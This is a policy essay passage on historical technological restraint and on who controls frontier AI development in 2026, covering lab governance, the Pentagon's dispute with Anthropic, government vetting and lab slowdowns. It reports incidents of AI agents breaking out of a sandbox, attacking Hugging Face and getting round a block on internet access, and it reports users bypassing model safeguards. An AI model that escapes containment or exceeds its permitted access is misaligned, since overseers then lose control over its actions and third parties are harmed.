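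Governments also kept much control over how many nuclear weapons they built and what they did with them. One commenter replying to Kulveit noted that the number of warheads has fallen since the Cold War and that countries have managed not to use them. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. So even nuclear weapons, the essay's best example of a technology that nobody could refuse, are much better evidence of a fixed course for a technology's invention than for its scale and use.

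### Which way missiles improved

Early American intercontinental missiles missed their targets by a mile or more. By the late 1980s the best could land within about a hundred metres. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that missiles became more accurate because particular organisations wanted accuracy and paid for it, not simply because engineers kept working on them.

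A missile's accuracy matters most against a small, hardened target such as an underground missile silo. As a rule of thumb, halving a warhead's miss distance is as effective against such a target as making its explosion eight times more powerful. Against a city, a few hundred metres make little difference. The US Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles, so it had good reason to pay for accuracy. The Navy designed its first Polaris submarine missiles mainly to threaten cities, and cared more about deploying a reliable weapon quickly. It pursued much greater accuracy later, when it too wanted to threaten hardened targets.

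The engineer Charles Stark Draper, whose laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the Polaris guidance system, spent decades promoting inertial guidance. This method uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out a missile's position without any outside signal, whereas some early missiles were steered partly by radio from the ground. Draper had considerable power over the form of the technology because he persuaded officers that his instruments could work and then trained many of the people who built them. But he needed customers, and officers decided what the missiles were for and how much accuracy mattered.

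MacKenzie's most persuasive comparison is with airliners, which used the same kind of instruments. A pilot can correct small errors by radio near an airport, so once the instruments were good enough, airlines had little reason to pay for greater accuracy and bought cheaper, more reliable systems instead. Engineers working with the same physics therefore improved different things for different customers. MacKenzie argues that a technological trend can work like a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who expect it to continue invest in it and fear that their rivals will do the same.

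His history does not show that anyone could easily have stopped ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union also built them and made them more accurate, though by a somewhat different technical route. Military rivalry probably favoured accuracy on both sides once each had decided to aim at the other's weapons.

### A cancelled airliner and a pause in the laboratory

Ellul admitted that the American refusal to build a supersonic airliner was an exception to his rule. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to helping pay for one, partly because Britain and France were already developing Concorde. Boeing later won the contract. In 1969 a panel of scientists led by the physicist Richard Garwin advised President Nixon to withdraw support, but Nixon wanted to continue. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere.

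Garwin's panel failed to persuade its president, as Oppenheimer's committee had failed to persuade Truman. This time, though, the project needed public money, and in March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop funding it. The Senate vote was 51 to 46, so three senators changing sides would have reversed it, but the House vote would still have gone against the project.

In the 55 years since the decision, no American manufacturer has put a supersonic airliner into service. The decision was easy to maintain because foreign competition was weak. Britain and France lost money on Concorde, airlines operated only 14 of them, and the last retired in 2003. The Soviet supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing's 747 was much slower but could carry far more people at a lower cost per seat. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the 1973 ban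 on civil supersonic flight over land, so the refusal may not last if a cheaper and quieter design appears.

In July 1974, the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. These experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours. No law required researchers to comply, but they appear to have done so.

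The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger. For some experiments they recommended bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the dangers came to look smaller than feared. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

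The scientists who asked for the pause also wanted the research to go ahead, so its short duration was hardly a defeat for them. They used the delay to change the form of the technology. They could do this partly because few laboratories had the necessary skills and a biologist who cheated could not publish the result without admitting it. Outsiders had some power too. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents considered them.

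### Biological weapons and a treaty that one side broke

In November 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons. His government judged them slow and unpredictable in battle, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also feared that poorer countries would learn from a large American programme how to threaten the United States cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It came into force in 1975 without a system of inspections, and more than a hundred countries eventually joined.

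The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. A factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so outsiders could not easily have proved what was going on.

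American officials suspected a Soviet violation by 1980, and in 1989 a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain and described the programme in detail. The United States still kept to the agreement and did not resume making biological weapons, because it did not expect to gain much by racing the Soviet Union.

Barnett and colleagues could cite this as support, since nuclear weapons were a powerful substitute. But the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, and it still employed tens of thousands of people on biological ones. Two governments with similar arsenals reached opposite conclusions about the value of the same technology. The "overwhelming advantage" that supposedly makes a technology irresistible is therefore partly a judgement by officials, who can be wrong.

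### What longer lists can show

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace listed many other technologies that people had restrained despite their apparent value, including human cloning, nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of people. Her most striking example is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators kept such vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s. Many of the people who died were poor, so a company had much less to gain from defying the caution than patients did. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people assume.

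These lists are good evidence that restraint happens but poor evidence of how often it succeeds. Grace and Maas were looking for lessons about restraining AI, so they had reason to look for successes. Some of the technologies that people "refused" may simply have been unprofitable or not very good. On the other side, Barnett and colleagues chose three famous failures: Catholic monarchs' attempts to control printing, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American limits on encryption in the 1990s. A commenter replied that China kept the secret of making silk from spreading west for several centuries, apparently by threatening to execute anyone who revealed it. All four cases concern whether a technology spread after it was invented, not whether anyone would invent it.

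Every list of refused technologies may omit the most thorough refusals, because a proposal that a committee quietly turned down leaves no product and perhaps no public record. Lists can also include refusals that were secretly broken. One compiled in 1985 might well have counted the Soviet Union's renunciation of biological weapons as a success. Other refusals are too recent to judge. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and 30 years without a cloned person cannot show that nobody will clone one in the next 30. Measuring how often refusal works would require a list of technologies that people considered feasible and valuable before anyone knew which ones would go ahead, which is much harder to compile than a list of examples.

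### What made refusal last

The decisions above are too few to rank causes with confidence, especially since several favourable conditions often occurred together. But they rule out some simple explanations.

| Technology | How long refusal held | Military value, as the government saw it | Could others detect cheating? | Who could build it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, United States | Not at all | Very high | Yes, once somebody tested one | At first, two governments | Large atomic bombs |
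| Supersonic airliner, United States | 55 years so far | Low | Yes | Boeing, with public money | Ordinary jets |
| Riskier DNA experiments | About seven months for most | Low at the time | Mostly, through publication | A small number of laboratories | The same research with weakened bacteria |
| Biological weapons, United States | Since 1969 | Low | Not reliably | Governments | Nuclear weapons |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Not at all | High | Not reliably | Governments | Nuclear weapons |

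Weak military value seems to have mattered most. Neither the small number of suppliers nor the prospect of detecting cheating prevented the hydrogen bomb. A government can give up a weapon it does not expect to be useful, as the United States did, even while a rival breaks the rules. When a government expects a large advantage, restraint depends more on the other conditions.

The ability to detect cheating would have helped the Fermi and Rabi proposal, had anyone tried it, and probably helped the biologists in 1974. Having few suppliers helps in a more practical way, because whoever wants to stop the work has fewer people to persuade or stop paying. Congress could end the American supersonic airliner with one budget decision because no company would finance it alone. If twenty firms had been building such airliners with their own money, Congress would have had to ban them.

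Refusing a technology is easier when there is a substitute, and people can sometimes create one on purpose, as governments did by supporting solar and wind power. Drago hopes that AI systems built for narrow jobs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, could substitute for fully general AI. They would have to satisfy armies as well as companies and patients. In 1949, Oppenheimer's committee proposed improving atomic bombs as a substitute for building the hydrogen bomb, but the Joint Chiefs wanted both.

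## Who can decide what about frontier AI?

Some earlier technologies were easier to stop because few organisations could build them, and very few can build frontier AI. In late 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offer the public the most capable models. Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business, now part of his rocket company SpaceX) and several Chinese companies are trying to catch up. The order changes quickly. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google had fallen behind again, and that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon seemed content to let others lead. That position is easier for them to take because each company has invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

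AI chips are also concentrated in a few countries and companies. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, the research institute Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the capacity was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Companies owned 80 per cent of it, up from 40 per cent in 2019. These shares are rough, because the survey covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since. Epoch AI later estimated that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together owned more than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Google holding about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use.

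Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features, so rival labs can depend on the same suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Marciniak calls a company's rules "private governance" when they set important conditions, such as who may use a model and for what, that the people affected can hardly negotiate.

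A lab can depend on a supplier without taking orders from it. A cloud company that tried to dictate a lab's research would risk losing one of its largest customers to a competitor. Cloud companies have more power when chips are scarce, because they can choose which customers get them first.

| Who | What they can start or stop | What they can redirect | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Training runs, releases and contracts | Chips and researchers, between projects | Boards, and governments on some sales and releases |
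| Boards and trusts | A chief executive's job, or a merger | The company's aims, by choosing who runs it | Controlling owners, and sometimes staff and suppliers acting together |
| Investors and lenders | Money for the next data centre | Little, unless they hold votes | Founders with a majority of the votes |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | A lab's access to compute | Scarce chips, between customers | Governments, through export rules |
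| Key researchers | Their own work | Their skills, to a rival | Managers, unless many researchers act together |
| The US government | Chip exports, foreign access to some models, its own purchases | Military use of what it buys | Courts and Congress |
| The Chinese government | Public release of models in China, purchases of foreign chips | The priorities of Chinese companies | Nobody inside China, though other governments control some chips it wants |

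### Who controls the companies

The founders of several AI companies far exceed Miliband's 10 per cent threshold for control, at least in votes, because some of their shares carry ten votes each.

| Company | Who has formal control | How |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, its founders | Together, a little over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61 per cent of the votes, with about 13 per cent of the shares |
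| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | About four-fifths of SpaceX's votes in the years before it absorbed his AI company in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The right to appoint and dismiss every director |
| Anthropic | A board, most of whose members a trust may choose | Special shares that give the trustees votes but no profits |

Meta's investors, without a majority, may well have got Zuckerberg to employ fewer people, but they did not get him to drop his virtual-reality project. Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, while he was spending heavily on virtual reality. One investor published an open letter asking for large job cuts and a limit on that spending. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs that November and announced 10,000 more cuts the following March, but the virtual-reality division lost about $16 billion in 2023, more than the year before.

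OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual structures to keep investors from having the final say. OpenAI had planned to end its non-profit's control of the company, but gave up the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. These two state officials, neither of them a technical expert, probably changed who controls one of the leading labs. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit Foundation kept about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, though new investors have since reduced both shares. It is less clear how much the Foundation would restrain the company, since nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the reorganisation.

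The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic but have no seats on its board. However, under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. The public fight at OpenAI in 2023 is the best evidence of what such a structure can withstand, and the Trust has not faced a similar one.

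### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no votes on it. Its six members were the chief executive, Sam Altman; the president, Greg Brockman; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever had sent the outsiders a 52-page memo criticising Altman. On 17 November Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman, announcing only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

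Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its compute, but it learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Sutskever later testified that the directors instead discussed a merger with Anthropic. On Sunday they hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

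Late on Tuesday the board agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. A law firm later reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company running without its staff. They could have let it collapse, which Toner reportedly argued might even be consistent with its mission to benefit humanity. But the researchers would have continued much the same work at Microsoft, so the directors had little power to stop that work.

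Veblen doubted that technicians would act together. OpenAI's did so in a weekend, though to restore a chief executive rather than replace one. Microsoft was also ready to hire them and supply their chips, and many were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. It is hard to know how much they cared about Altman, the work or the money, or whether AI would have developed differently if the dismissal had stood. Shear said the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

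Researchers have much less power when they leave one at a time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a team working on how to control future, more powerful systems. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI then broke up the team.

Even large groups of staff may be able to change only what their own employer does. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse, and other contractors took over. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

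### Investors, a president and Nvidia

Investors sold AI shares heavily in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

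Investors who sell a company's shares can make its next data centre more expensive to fund, but the sale doesn't cancel a data centre. If the share price falls by a quarter, the company has to issue a third more shares to raise the same amount. Investors have more power over the pace of OpenAI and Anthropic, which need outside money, than over that of Google, which can pay for much of its building from profits. This power is mostly collective, since a fund that sells alone hardly moves the price.

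The market may also have affected who runs Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November after reports of an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, and the board rejected his offer to return. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that President Trump wrote on 22 November that he hoped Nvidia would take Huang back. The board reinstated him the next day.

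Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump intervention*, wrote that Nvidia's board had apparently reinstated Huang at Trump's behest. According to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, administration officials spent the weekend planning Huang's return and gave the company assurances. Nvidia's directors said they were satisfied with Huang's candour and ability to lead, and that input from "senior levels" of the government had convinced them he posed no security risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, a commentator's weekly survey of AI news, wrote that Trump intervened because the market had dropped too far for him to stay out of it.

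An American president has no legal authority to choose a private company's chief executive, but his government decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad. In April 2025 it imposed licence rules that shut the company out of China, which had provided 13 per cent of its revenue the year before. That summer, after months of lobbying by Huang, it let some sales resume. Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China more advanced chips, and Semafor reported pointed criticism from Republicans who favour a harder line. Nvidia's board therefore has good reason to listen to the president, even if nobody threatens it.

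Trump therefore seems to have had real power over who runs Nvidia, which is different from power over what it makes. Colette Kress, the finance chief who ran the company in the meantime, would probably have kept selling the same chips to the same customers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had used special versions of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025, and that July it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked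 Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that no supplier should hold a veto over the armed forces. The disagreement was partly about who should judge which uses were acceptable. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights, but the company knew more about how its model was likely to fail.

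The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep out suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that buying from Anthropic was dangerous and the second that the department needed Claude. Amodei refused on 26 February.

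The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which Altman said included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic and the Pentagon still kept negotiating. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memo describing Anthropic as a hostile party, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

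Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the first designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Declined to suspend the second designation while it heard the case |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the first designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors |
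| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation, by two votes to one |

In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, without first giving it a chance to respond. In September the appeals court majority in Washington rejected the retaliation claim. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin had found no evidence that Anthropic could cause this remotely, but a model might also refuse a task because of its training, which is closer to what worried the majority. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that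 it probably would.

Neither court required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* cites a government lawyer who expected the move to finish by 30 September. By April, less than two months after Trump's ban, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

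The Pentagon largely got its way over what its suppliers may forbid. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer and, by its own account, billions of dollars in other business. Its refusal mattered less because OpenAI was willing to step in. It may still have influenced what OpenAI asked for, since Altman claimed that OpenAI's deal limited the same two uses. If every leading lab had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel a lab to change them. The government could stop buying from Anthropic, but so far it has not been able to make other companies do the same.

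### Vetting models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of powerful models before their release. Companies may give officials access for up to 30 days beforehand. Concern about Anthropic's model Mythos prompted the order, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Anthropic had at first declined to release Mythos publicly because of what it could do to the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

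The government had another way to stop a model. Later in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users had bypassed the models' safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline for everyone, and more than two weeks passed before it began restoring access. A lab that knows this can happen may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

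The White House met its 1 August deadline for working out the details of its framework for testing AI models and discussed them with leading technology companies three days later. But it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the large companies had read it by then and most open-source developers had not. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the government to publish it.

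Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan exempts lower-cost open models. This spares small developers a burden that a large company would hardly notice, and such models are usually less capable. But nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, so only a review before release could prevent harm. Secrecy also makes the plan hard to assess, because if a lab delays or changes a model after a review, outsiders cannot tell whether officials caused it.

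Other governments have stronger powers on paper. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in Europe. Neither can prevent an American lab from training a model or selling it in the United States.

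### Are the leaders of AI an elite?

Scientists and engineers of the 1960s met few of the five signs political scientists used to identify an elite. The people who run frontier AI meet more of them. They have direct access to positions of command, since they head the companies and presidents take their calls. Many also share a background. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI, Amodei worked there before starting Anthropic, and Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, the London lab that Demis Hassabis co-founded and Google bought in 2014.

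They also share some beliefs, chiefly that AI will soon transform the world. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but Zuckerberg did not. They disagree about regulation, and some now fund opposing political campaigns. Brockman helped to fund a group that backs candidates who favour light regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. This spending is some evidence that they want political power, though perhaps only over laws that affect their business.

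Of these signs, they most clearly lack the ability to act together. When the Pentagon shut out Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract within hours. Several of them supported slowing development in 2026, but a slowdown is harder to coordinate than to support.

These people also owe their positions to different things. Zuckerberg and Musk hold power mainly as founders and owners. Altman is not a research scientist and held no shares in OpenAI in 2023, when its staff's loyalty and Microsoft's backing saved his job. Amodei, a physicist by training, is both an expert and a founder. Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, comes closest to a technocrat in the strict sense, and he works for a company that other people control. DeepMind's leaders asked Google for several years for a legal structure that would give the lab more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting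 it.

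## What happened when the heads of the labs asked to slow down?

In 2026 the heads of several frontier labs said publicly that AI should develop more slowly. That year is a useful test because the two traditions predict different outcomes when the people in charge want to slow down. If those people hold the power, development slows by roughly as much as they want. If competition or the technology constrains them, development continues at the same pace despite what they say. If the labs distrust each other, the outcome would fall in between, with each lab slowing a little on its own where it would lose little by doing so, and offering to slow much more if its rivals did the same.

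The test works only if the leaders mean what they say. A leader who didn't want to slow down but wanted to seem responsible would also give speeches and carry on, and we would learn nothing from that about technology or competition. Actions that require a lab to give something up are therefore better evidence than statements.

### From Davos to the first halt

At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer to slow down if every competitor did too. Altman (2026) was vaguer in *Our principles*, a statement of OpenAI's aims published in April. He expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments and rival labs to solve serious safety problems before going further, and wrote that labs alone should not make the key decisions about AI. He also defended buying "huge amounts of compute" while OpenAI's revenue was still relatively small.

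In June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research institute, argued against any lab pausing alone. A company might argue this because it is in an assurance game, where it would pause if it trusted the others to do the same, or because it wants to carry on regardless.

The employees went further than their managers. In July more than 1,100 people who worked at frontier labs signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gives 1,134 signatures, and other counts exceed 1,200. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping. Veblen doubted that technicians in different companies would ever agree on anything beyond their own work. The signatories did agree, but a petition is much weaker than the strike he imagined because it leaves the decision with the managers.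 OpenAI's staff, by contrast, got their way in 2023 because they were ready to leave.

In the same month, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of a sandbox, a walled-off computer environment. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, moved to shut the agents down, and later that month stopped training for two weeks while it improved its security. It disclosed the halt on 18 August. Some of the training continued, as the title of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) makes clear.

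By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was arguing that the labs could not deal with the risks alone and calling for common safety standards. Outlook Business noted that OpenAI had recently introduced a model called GPT-6 Astra. In its own safety assessment, the company called the model a significant increase in cybersecurity capabilities.

### One essay and three endorsements

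On 12 September Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the most detailed case for slowing down yet from the head of a leading lab. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because labs were using AI to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

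Amodei had thought that calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk.

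His plan had three steps. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, whatever its rivals did. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need help from governments to do this, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China.

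Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. That would let others check a slowdown but would not cause one, and the slowdown itself depended on other people. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that the co-ordinated slowdown he was asking for would gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead over China.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. If any group could change the pace of American AI by agreement, it is probably these three and Amodei. But they agreed only that development should be slower, without saying how much slower, when to start, or who would check.

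On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, challenged the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks had a point, since no law stops a company from delaying the training of its next model. But his challenge is a poor test of sincerity, because even a sincere lab would refuse if it expected its rivals to race.

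Within days OpenAI did stop alone, although not because of Sacks. On 20 September one of its agents, which was not supposed to have internet access, sent questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up website addresses. When OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September, it had again stopped training its most capable models and had also stopped running them. That same week, Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council and called for shared standards. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Trump, who had just agreed with President Xi to share information about AI's dangers, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

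OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Including the July halt, OpenAI stopped at least some of its training for about 25 days, or roughly a fifth of the time between late July and the end of November. This is evidence against the view that a lab in a race cannot stop even briefly while its rivals carry on.

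However, both halts followed a security failure, and OpenAI said it would restart once it had fixed the fault. Halting after a failure does not show that a lab could slow down permanently. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, each more capable than its predecessor.

### Six weeks, a hundred people and fourteen days

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No accident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its models' alignment, meaning how well their aims match what people intend, and to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow down but still called pausing AI development "both infeasible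 and undesirable", because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first and believed it could be safe.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

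| Company | What it held back | For how long | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some of its training | Two weeks from late July | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Training and running its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | An agent had got round a block on internet access |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |
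| Anthropic | Using each new frontier model to improve future ones | 14 days per model, as an experiment | A first step towards a speed limit |

Amodei proposed that the law should make labs wait before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose a lab finishes a better model every three months. With no wait, its researchers could use each new model immediately to develop the next. With a 90-day wait, they would always be working with the previous model, and people would have three months to study the new one before it was used to develop another.

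Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought it would hardly matter. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he considered slightly too low. This is presumably because research continues while the training run waits, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November and make up most of the lost time.

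The same model suggests that the 14-day wait could have a larger effect than the six-week delay, which made the headlines. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stressed that these numbers are very uncertain.

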